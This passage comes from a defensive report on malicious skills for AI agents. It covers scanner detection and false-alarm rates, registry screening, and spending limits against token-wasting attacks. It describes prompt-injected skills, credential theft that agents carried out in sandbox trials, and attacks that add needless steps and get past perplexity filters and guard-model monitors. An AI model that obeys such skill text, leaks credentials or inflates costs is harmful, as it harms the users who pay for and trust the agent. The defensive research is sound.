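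SkillLite, by Ou and colleagues, reduces the expense by running a small model on the user's own hardware, which also means a company needn't send private skills to an outside provider. Conventional software first collects suspicious passages. The model then infers from SKILL.md what the skill is for and which abilities it should need, and checks the passages against that. Checking one skill takes about 27 seconds. Without the comparison with the stated purpose, detection on one benchmark fell from 96.1% to 29.2%, because the model classified hardly any skills as malicious.

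### Trial runs

Reviewers can run a skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot reach anything valuable. If they plant a fake password there and the password leaves the sandbox, they have strong evidence of theft. They can also see what any code the skill downloads does, which they cannot learn from the skill's own files.

A trial run that shows no harmful behavior is much weaker evidence, because the harmful step may need a different request or more time than the trial allows. *MalSkillBench*, for example, stopped each run after six minutes.

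The result of a sandbox trial also depends on which agent runs the skill. Chen and colleagues ran their synthetic skills with fake credentials and found that Claude Opus 4.6 leaked the credentials in one of 150 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12 of 236. The two models faced different sets of skills, so these rates are a poor basis for ranking them. They do suggest that a hostile skill can look safe in a trial with a cautious agent and still be unsafe for a user whose agent is less cautious.

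### Detection and false-alarm rates

The largest shared test is *MalSkillBench*, with 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. About four-fifths of the malicious ones are synthetic. A language model made these by inserting attack patterns into real skills, using patterns taken from malicious Python packages and collections of prompt injections. The researchers kept the skills that passed a trial run. For prompt injections, a run also counted as a pass if the agent noticed the instruction and refused it, so some of these "verified" attacks never took effect.

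The table gives the share of malicious skills that each scanner caught and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flagged. The false-alarm rates for SCS and SkillsMetric follow from their published precision and recall.

| Scanner | Malicious skills in the test | Caught | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with LLM | *MalSkillBench*, mostly synthetic | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with LLM | *MalSkillBench*, mostly synthetic | 92.7% | 36.6% |
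| AI-Infra-Guard | *MalSkillBench*, mostly synthetic | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | *MalSkillBench*, mostly synthetic | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | *MalSkillBench*, mostly synthetic | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| SkillLite (Ou and colleagues) | *MalSkillBench*, mostly synthetic | 86.9% | 5.1% |
| SkillLite (Ou and colleagues) | 157 real | 73.7% | 4.8% |
| *MalSkills* | 100 real | 92% | 5% |
| SCS (Zhao and colleagues), average of five models | 117 real | 95.2% | About 24% |
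| SkillsMetric (Chen and colleagues) | 266 synthetic | 62.4% | About 5% |

Every scanner in the table misses some hostile skills, and those that miss the fewest tend to flag the largest number of harmless ones. SkillLite has the best balance on the shared test, but its detection rate was 13 percentage points lower on real malicious skills.

VirusTotal's results need the most careful interpretation. It caught 87.9% of the 703 real malicious skills in the benchmark because most of them deliver conventional malware, which it recognises. It caught 99.3% of those but only three of the 33 that steal credentials. Its very low false-alarm rate is also misleading, because the harmless skills came from ClawHub after passing the registry's screening. That screening includes VirusTotal, so most of the skills it would have flagged had probably already been removed.

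In the benchmark's detailed results, Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of prompt injection attacks, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the strongest scanner "collapses" on them. The other scanners did do worse on prompt injection than on malicious code. AI-Infra-Guard's detection rate, for example, fell from 99.2% to 74.8%.

General defences against prompt injection did badly at separating malicious skills from harmless ones. One of them, Attention Tracker, flagged all 3,944 malicious skills and all 4,000 harmless ones. Another, Llama Guard 3, flagged six harmless skills but caught 12.9% of the malicious ones.

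A scanner's published false-positive rate may not hold on a different set of skills. When Zhao and colleagues ran *MalSkills* on their own 234 skills, it wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless ones on average, compared with 5% in its original test. The choice of model doesn't explain the increase, because with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both teams used, the rate rose from 14% to 74%. Different harmless skills or different settings might explain it, and Zhao and colleagues have a competing scanner.

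### When most alarms are false

Malicious skills are rare in most registries, which makes even a good scanner's alarms hard to act on. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills and 160 of them are malicious, which is about the rate that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed in January. A scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones:

- Malicious skills flagged: 0.95 × 160 = 152
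- Harmless skills flagged: 0.05 × 99,840 = 4,992
- Total alarms: 5,144

Only 152 of the 5,144 alarms, or about 3%, are correct. At ten minutes each, a reviewer would need 857 hours to check them all. During an attack like the one on ClawHub in early February, when Koi judged 11.9% of skills malicious, about 72% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct.

When malicious skills are rare, reducing false alarms matters more than catching the last few of them. In this example, catching every malicious skill would add eight correct alarms, while lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 4% would remove 998 wrong ones. For half of the alarms to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag only about 0.15% of harmless skills.

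The example looks better for users, because a skill that passes the scan has roughly a one in 12,000 chance of being malicious, compared with one in 625 before the scan. The lower estimate assumes that the scanner catches every kind of attack equally well, which the benchmark results contradict.

Running a second scanner on the flagged skills would help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 394 skills would fail both checks, and 144 of them (37%) would be malicious. But the errors probably overlap, because different scanners make mistakes on the same things. Security tools trigger false alarms in SkillsMetric, and installation instructions and remote downloads trigger them in *MalSkills*.

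Real scans have raised fewer false alarms than the example suggests. In the seven-registry scan by *MalSkills*, reviewers did not confirm 220 of the flagged skills, or 0.15% of all skills scanned. A 5% false-alarm rate would have produced about 7,500 false alarms. SCS flagged 2,473 of 66,157 ClawHub skills, and a quarter of those flags were correct. At its benchmark false-alarm rate, it would have raised over 15,000 false alarms.

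One likely reason is that the benchmarks draw many of their harmless skills from the most popular ones, which may do more and so give a scanner more to flag. The scanners may also have missed more malicious skills in the field than in the tests, but nobody knows how many they let through.

### What registries check

ClawHub began its VirusTotal scans in February 2026, and by March it also had its own moderation system, according to *MalSkills*. At that time skills.sh used scanners from three security companies, Gen Digital, Socket and Snyk, and another registry, Skills Directory, advertised security checks. The researchers still confirmed 262 undisclosed malicious skills on the three registries, 230 of them on ClawHub. They had reported the skills to the registries but had not yet received confirmation.

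ClawHub rescans skills daily, which partly addresses the problem of checks going out of date. A rescan can catch an update to a skill's files, or malware that the scanner didn't recognise the day before. It is much less effective against a linked page like AIR's.

Registries do eventually remove malicious skills. Zhao and colleagues collected their ClawHub skills on 20 April, more than two months after the VirusTotal scans began, and the collection still included 552 skills from the two largest malicious publishers. By 15 July all 552 were gone. Of the 627 malicious skills in the collection, the registry's records still listed 23, 19 labelled malicious and four labelled suspicious.

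Snyk recommends that registries hold back any skill with a critical finding until a person has reviewed it. In its February audit, 534 of 3,984 skills had such a finding, and Snyk confirmed 76 skills as malicious, so at most about one review in seven would have uncovered an attack. At 500 submissions a day, roughly ClawHub's rate that month, a registry would need about 67 reviews a day, which a small team could manage. A backlog of a million existing skills with the same share of findings would require 134,000 reviews.

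### Looking for waste

None of these scanners has a category for skills that waste tokens. *MalSkillBench* and Chen and colleagues both use "resource abuse" to mean things like secretly mining cryptocurrency or overloading a machine. SCS drops any instruction that involves no security-relevant operation, so it would drop a request to reconsider an answer from every angle before the analysis began. SkillLite comes closest, because it looks for attempts to take over the agent's control flow and tests whether the skill needs the abilities it uses. But the abilities test would not distinguish a converter that checks each document twenty times from one that checks it once, because both need the same abilities.

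A reviewer checking for theft can also look for something definite, such as a password and the address it goes to. To judge waste, the reviewer has to weigh the compute an extra step uses, which depends on the length of the context and on caching, against the errors it prevents, as with the repeated invoice checks. The skill's text often doesn't show how many steps there will be. In Clawdrain a script controls when the result is released, and in Convergent Detour Hijacking every extra call goes to a legitimate skill.

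Program analysis could in principle detect a script that withholds a result it already has. A more general approach would be to measure token use in a sandbox, with and without the skill. If token use varies between runs as much as Bai and colleagues found, three runs with the skill and three without would normally be enough to detect a fivefold increase. An increase of 67%, like the one measured for Convergent Detour Hijacking with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would take about eight runs of each kind to detect with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level. An increase of 20% would take about 55 of each kind.

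Even a clear increase in token use wouldn't prove that anything was wrong, since an agent may need more tokens with a useful skill than without one. The reviewer would still have to judge whether the extra work improved the result. A spending limit at run time doesn't require that judgement, because it can stop the work whatever the reason for the increase.

### Curated catalogues and open registries

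A curated catalogue lists only skills that someone has examined and accepted. The main argument for it is that people can review a small number of skills properly. At half an hour per skill, one reviewer could examine 100 in a little over a working week, but a million would take about 250 working years. Curators can also judge whether a fifth check is necessary, which no current scanner assesses.

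Snyk offers some evidence for curation. It found no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, while on ClawHub its scanners reported suspicious downloads in 10.9% of skills and malicious code in 5.3%. As Snyk acknowledges, this compares one registry's most popular skills with all the skills on the other. The top 100 were also selected by popularity, which publishers can inflate, rather than by review. Snyk also supplies one of the scanners that skills.sh uses.

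Curation can also make matters worse when it misses a hostile skill, because the skill then gains the catalogue's reputation, as AIR's did. Nine of the top 100 skills on skills.sh fetch content from third parties, so what the agent reads can change after even a careful review.

Someone who needs a skill for an obscure file format is more likely to find it in an open registry, where anyone can publish and authors can correct mistakes without waiting for approval. Open registries are also easier for outsiders to audit. Koi, Snyk and the academic teams could find malicious skills because the files were public, and they couldn't have audited a private catalogue in the same way. Curators also have their own interests, and a company that runs both an agent and its catalogue might be slow to admit a competitor's skill.

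The argument for a reviewed list is stronger when an agent holds passwords or works unattended, because one bad skill can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. An organisation can get most of the benefits of both a reviewed list and an open registry by choosing skills from the registry and keeping its own short catalogue. If it uses 30 skills, it can read all 30, record their hashes and block everything else. It would then have to review each update and periodically recheck any outside page the skills depend on.

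## Limiting what an installed skill can spend

A spending limit applies to all of an agent's work, whether an extra step is malicious, careless or useful, so a limit low enough to stop an attack may also stop a legitimate job. OWASP's category of unbounded consumption also applies regardless of intent, so it covers a runaway heartbeat as well as Clawdrain.

### Output caps

Zheng and Chen tested an output cap as a defence against SkillBloat. For each of their 50 tasks, they reran the most expensive rewritten skill through a proxy, a program between the agent and the model. The proxy limited the agent's total output to twice what the agent normally wrote for that task with the original skill.

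| Agent and model | Token factor, no cap | Token factor, capped | Tasks completed, no cap | Tasks completed, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7-Flash | 9.31 | 1.36 | 80% | 62% |
| Claude Code, GLM-5 | 5.42 | 1.24 | 92% | 48% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 Mini | 10.15 | 1.39 | 92% | 68% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 6.01 | 1.34 | 88% | 64% |

The cap removed most of the extra token use, but the agents failed a third to a half of the tasks. One likely reason is that some of the rewritten skills put the extra checks before the main task, so a run could use up its allowance before starting that task.

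The cap may still be worth having. If the user noticed every failure and successfully repeated those tasks with the original skill, total use would average about 1.7 to 1.8 times the normal amount, far below the uncapped figures.

Users would find this cap hard to set. Zheng and Chen knew the normal output for each task because they had run it three times with the original skill, but a user with a new request has no such figure. They also tested the cap only on malicious skills, so the test doesn't show how often it would interrupt legitimate ones. For example, a cap based on one-page invoices might stop the same skill halfway through a 60-page contract.

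### Why the output cap also reduced input

Most tokens in these runs were input, which the proxy didn't limit. Zheng and Chen don't explain why input fell too, but it follows from the agent loop. The model has to write each tool call as output, so once the output allowance runs out, it can't make another call and doesn't reread the context.

That alone doesn't explain factors as low as 1.24 to 1.39. If the attacked agents wrote as much per call as usual, twice the output would allow twice as many calls, and input would more than double because the context grows from call to call. So the attacked agents must have written more per call, or stopped early for some other reason.

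The meditation-log task supports the first explanation. Judging from its token counts and prices, GPT-5.5 wrote about 700 tokens with the original skill and about 14,000 with the rewritten one. If each command, file edit and final answer took one call, the model wrote roughly 180 tokens per call normally and 350 under attack. A cap of 1,400 tokens would have stopped the attacked run after about four calls, the number the normal run needed.

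An output cap is less effective when the agent writes little on each call. In Clawdrain's most demanding setting, Gemini used 218,697 input tokens but produced 1,273 output tokens. Even a cap of 2,000 output tokens, which is too low for much useful work, would have let that run finish. An output cap also does not directly limit a long SKILL.md or a verbose tool result, since both are input.

### Budgets for total tokens or money

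A budget for all tokens, or their price, covers documentation, extra steps and verbose results together. It limits the absolute loss, but a budget large enough for long jobs allows a lot of waste in short ones. For example, a limit of 3 million input tokens would suit the 40-call job described earlier, which used 2 million. The honest headline job used 10,500, so a hostile skill could multiply its input by 285 before reaching the limit.

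Several products now offer budgets of this kind. GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026) describes a limit on the credits a coding session can use. When an interactive session reaches the limit, Copilot prompts the user to raise or adjust it and then continues from where it stopped. A non-interactive run ends. According to Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic Adds Dollar Caps to Claude Agent Sessions*, Anthropic added a dollar limit to Claude Managed Agents, its hosted agent service, on 7 August 2026. A session that reaches the limit pauses and keeps its history, so it can resume if the developer raises it.

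Pausing could prevent some of the failures in the SkillBloat test because the agent keeps its unfinished work. The user still has to decide whether to spend more money on the job, and may not know that a skill wasted the money already spent.

Spending can also exceed these limits. GitHub calls its limit a "soft cap" because Copilot can count what a response used only after receiving it. Claude Code can set a dollar budget for a run, and two small tests suggest that this limit works in much the same way. In *Why --max-budget-usd Is Not a Hard Cap*, Ozmen set a budget of 5 cents for a long essay and paid 15.2 cents. In LinuxJedi's *When the docs fall short*, a run with a budget of 1 cent cost about 8 cents before it ended with a budget error.

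In both tests, one long response caused the overshoot. An agent that makes many short calls should exceed its budget by a smaller proportion, since the program can stop it after any call. Capping the length of each response would also help. On Opus 5.5, for example, a 4,000-token cap limits the output charge to 8 cents per response.

A session budget also does little to limit spending on scheduled work. In Docker's tool for running agents, the budget covers a whole session, including any sub-agents, and doesn't reset with each message, but a new session gets a new budget. An agent that starts a new session for each of 48 daily heartbeats could spend $24 a day under a 50-cent session limit.

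A limit per day or month closes that gap. Anthropic documents a gateway that lets an organisation set such limits for each developer. Before every request, the gateway checks the developer's spending for the current period and refuses the request if it is over the limit. This caps the bill, but a wasteful skill can use up the limit and block the developer's other work until the period ends.

OpenClaw's page on token costs explains how to see spending by response and by session but doesn't describe any limit on it. If a connection breaks before the provider reports a response's usage, OpenClaw can't count that usage and marks the total as incomplete. A budget based on that total would miss the cost of the response.

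### Limits on calls and retries

A limit on tool calls directly restricts procedures that add extra steps. A lower limit would have reduced the damage in OverServe, where the agent kept checking an unfinished process until it ran out of turns. But a limit of 40 turns would also end a legitimate coding job that needed more.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026), which introduced the tool-server attack discussed earlier, tested limits on tool calls and on total tokens. Both limits held down maximum resource use, but for most models the attack's success rate stayed high even when the limits were tight. An attack counted as successful only if the agent answered correctly, so the agents usually finished their tasks, unlike those under SkillBloat's output cap. The difference probably arose because the tool-server attack adapted to the limits, while Zheng and Chen had optimised their skills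 without a cap.

Another approach is to stop only calls that make no progress. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes a feature that does this, which was off by default as of July 2026. When enabled, it warns after 10 calls to the same tool with the same arguments and blocks the pattern after 20 if the results are also identical. It also looks for repeated checks on a background process, so it should catch some cases like OverServe. However, it could also stop an agent that is waiting for a slow but genuine job.

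Clawdrain wouldn't normally trigger this detector, because the stage number changes as the agent advances. The detector also examines each run separately, so waste spread over many heartbeats doesn't add up to a warning. A related check, on by default, ends the run if the agent makes the same call three times and gets exactly the same result. It operates only just after OpenClaw has compacted an overfull context and retried.

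Retry limits suit failing procedures, but blocking one script may not end the spending. In the March version of the Clawdrain study, Dong and colleagues report that after Gemini concluded the hostile skill was faulty, it tried the ordinary skill, searched the web for other sources, shut down stuck processes and went back to the original service. The failed run took more than 11 minutes, compared with under two for a successful attack. A retry limit on the hostile script would not have stopped most of these fallback steps, so it needs to be combined with a budget for the whole run.

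### Limits on text entering the context

Dong and colleagues propose a size limit for SKILL.md but didn't test one. It would reduce the tokens used by oversized documentation but might exclude a legitimate skill with a long manual. OpenClaw already has such limits, and Codex refuses to load an oversized skill through OpenClaw. Size limits would do little against SkillBloat, because most of its extra tokens came from additional commands and file edits.

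Verbose outputs need a different limit. OpenClaw cuts each tool result to 64,000 characters for models with context windows of at least 200,000 tokens, 32,000 characters for windows of at least 100,000 tokens, and 16,000 characters for smaller windows. At four characters per token, those limits are about 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. OpenClaw would therefore not shorten the unneeded 10,000-token result in the earlier example if the model's window held at least 200,000 tokens.

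It also matters which part of a long result is cut. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* describes a setting that keeps the beginning and end and removes the middle. That works for many logs, where the last lines explain the failure, but it would lose an invoice in the middle of a long export, and the agent might then make another call to recover it. A second Docker setting limits the total size of old tool calls and replaces the excess with a placeholder. It covers the arguments the model wrote as well as the results, which helps against procedures that require long arguments.

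### Separate contexts for skills

A developer can also run a skill in a sub-agent, which works in its own context and returns only its answer. Suppose a session already has 60,000 tokens of context when the user requests a job that takes ten calls, each adding 2,000 tokens. In the main session, those calls read a total of 690,000 input tokens. If the session continues for another 20 calls, rereading the job's 20,000 tokens adds 400,000 more.

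A sub-agent that starts with 20,000 tokens would use 290,000 for the same ten calls. The main session would need one call of 60,000 tokens to start the sub-agent, plus about 10,000 over the next 20 calls to reread its 500-token answer. The total would fall from 1,090,000 to 360,000. Caching would reduce the saving, because the provider has probably cached the main session's history but would charge full price for much of the sub-agent's new context.

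Running a skill in a sub-agent with a separate context limits the lasting effect of verbose output, but not the number of calls. A sub-agent caught in a false verification procedure can keep making calls, and the user may be even less likely to notice. Some legitimate skills would also work less well without the main conversation. For example, an invoice skill might include a customer the user had excluded ten messages earlier, because that message isn't in its context.

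### Prompt filters and monitors

Zhou and colleagues also tested defences that try to recognise an attack instead of limiting the resources it uses. One was a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Such filters can catch the garbled strings in some automated attacks. The researchers scored the user's request and the tool's first response, and set the threshold at the highest score among ordinary tool descriptions. The attack scored less than a third of the threshold with each of the three scoring models, because its text was ordinary prose.

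Monitoring the agent's behaviour didn't work much better. The researchers asked the model whether it should stop, and gave the full record of the run to two guard models, which classify content as safe or unsafe. Each monitor flagged the tool-server attack less than 3% of the time, though they often flagged another attack that distracts the model with an unrelated reasoning problem. The extra steps in the tool-server attack looked like part of the tool's normal procedure, and nothing in them was unsafe by the guard models' criteria.

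These tests used tool servers in a simulator, but hostile skills would probably be at least as hard to recognise, since skills normally prescribe steps. Zhou and colleagues suggest, as future work, comparing an agent's behaviour with a normal pattern for the same tool. That might catch a tenfold increase, but the 67% increase reported for Convergent Detour Hijacking would be hard to detect because it is within the ordinary variation between runs. A newly installed skill also has no history to compare.

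### Less authority for skill text

Dong and colleagues also propose, again without testing, separating a skill's instructions from the platform's and giving them less authority. Their argument rests partly on the mistaken belief that all of SKILL.md enters OpenClaw's system prompt. The proposal still makes sense, because descriptions do appear there, and a skill could be written to change how the agent behaves in unrelated work, for example by making every later answer longer. The same rule would also restrict a legitimate skill meant to apply a house style to all of a company's documents.

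Giving a skill's instructions lower authority helps less when the skill adds needless steps to its own job, because a fifth check of an invoice may not conflict with any higher-priority instruction. A user could write a rule against repeated checks, but the Skill-Inject results suggest that models would follow it only some of the time. A program that counts calls and enforces a limit doesn't depend on the model following the rule.

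Users can also keep a skill away from agents that don't need it. OpenClaw lets them list the skills each agent may see, so an agent that runs overnight could have two skills instead of fifty. OpenClaw warns that this list doesn't restrict the shell, so an agent with shell access may still be able to open the files of a skill that isn't on its list.

### Charging individual skills

Dong and colleagues also propose per-skill budgets, which are likewise untested. These would limit one suspicious skill without restricting the rest of the session. They require attributing resource use to individual skills, which is difficult when one skill makes the agent use another.

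The following trace uses invented numbers. A user asks for the total of an invoice, and the agent loads a hostile "organiser" skill that directs it to two legitimate skills.

| Call | What the agent does | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the request and loads the organiser | 10,000 |
| 2 | Loads the PDF skill, as the organiser instructs | 12,000 |
| 3 | Extracts the invoice's text | 15,000 |
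| 4 | Extracts the text again, as the organiser instructs | 20,000 |
| 5 | Loads the spreadsheet skill, as the organiser instructs | 25,000 |
| 6 | Recalculates the total | 28,000 |
| 7 | Gives the answer | 30,000 |

The job uses 140,000 input tokens. Without the organiser, the agent would load the PDF skill, extract the text once and answer, for a total of 41,000. The organiser is therefore responsible for 99,000 extra tokens, but three plausible accounting rules give other figures:

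| Charged to | Skill loaded most recently | Skill that started the chain | Skill that added the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | 12,000 | 130,000 | 12,000 |
| PDF skill | 60,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Spreadsheet skill | 58,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| No skill | 10,000 | 10,000 | 70,000 |

Attributing usage to the most recently loaded skill is simple, but it understates the organiser's usage and overstates that of the PDF and spreadsheet skills. Attributing usage to each skill whenever the model reads its instructions or results has the same flaw, but it handles verbose outputs better because a huge result counts against the skill that returned it each time the model reads it.

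Counting a chain's tokens against the skill that started it identifies the organiser. With a limit of 50,000 tokens, the organiser would go over on the fifth call, when the agent already has the text it needs. But this rule also counts the one extraction the job required, and a legitimate organiser that coordinated several necessary skills would reach the limit just as quickly.

Comparing the job with a clean run is the fairest method, but it means doing the work twice. Ordinary runs also vary so much that a single comparison could attribute thousands of tokens to the wrong skill.

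Programmers face a similar problem when they measure where a program spends its time. They often report both the time a function uses itself and the total including everything it calls. An agent could report both figures for skills, but a running program keeps a record of which function called which, whereas the agent's software records only that the model requested a tool, not which skill led to the request. If the user's request would have led the agent to the PDF skill anyway, the second call has two causes. The software could have the model name the responsible skill, but a hostile skill's text might influence the answer.

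It is also unclear when a chain ends. After Gemini abandoned Clawdrain's faulty procedure, it ran web searches that resulted from the hostile skill but no longer followed the skill's instructions. A per-skill budget that stopped counting at that point would miss much of the resource use the skill caused.

Running an untrusted skill in its own sub-agent would make the boundary clearer, since everything the sub-agent does could count against one budget. Docker's tool normally counts sub-agents and skills against a single budget for the run, but developers can also give individual agents their own budgets. The developer would still have to choose the amount, and if the sub-agent returned an unfinished job, the main agent might have to start again at the user's expense.
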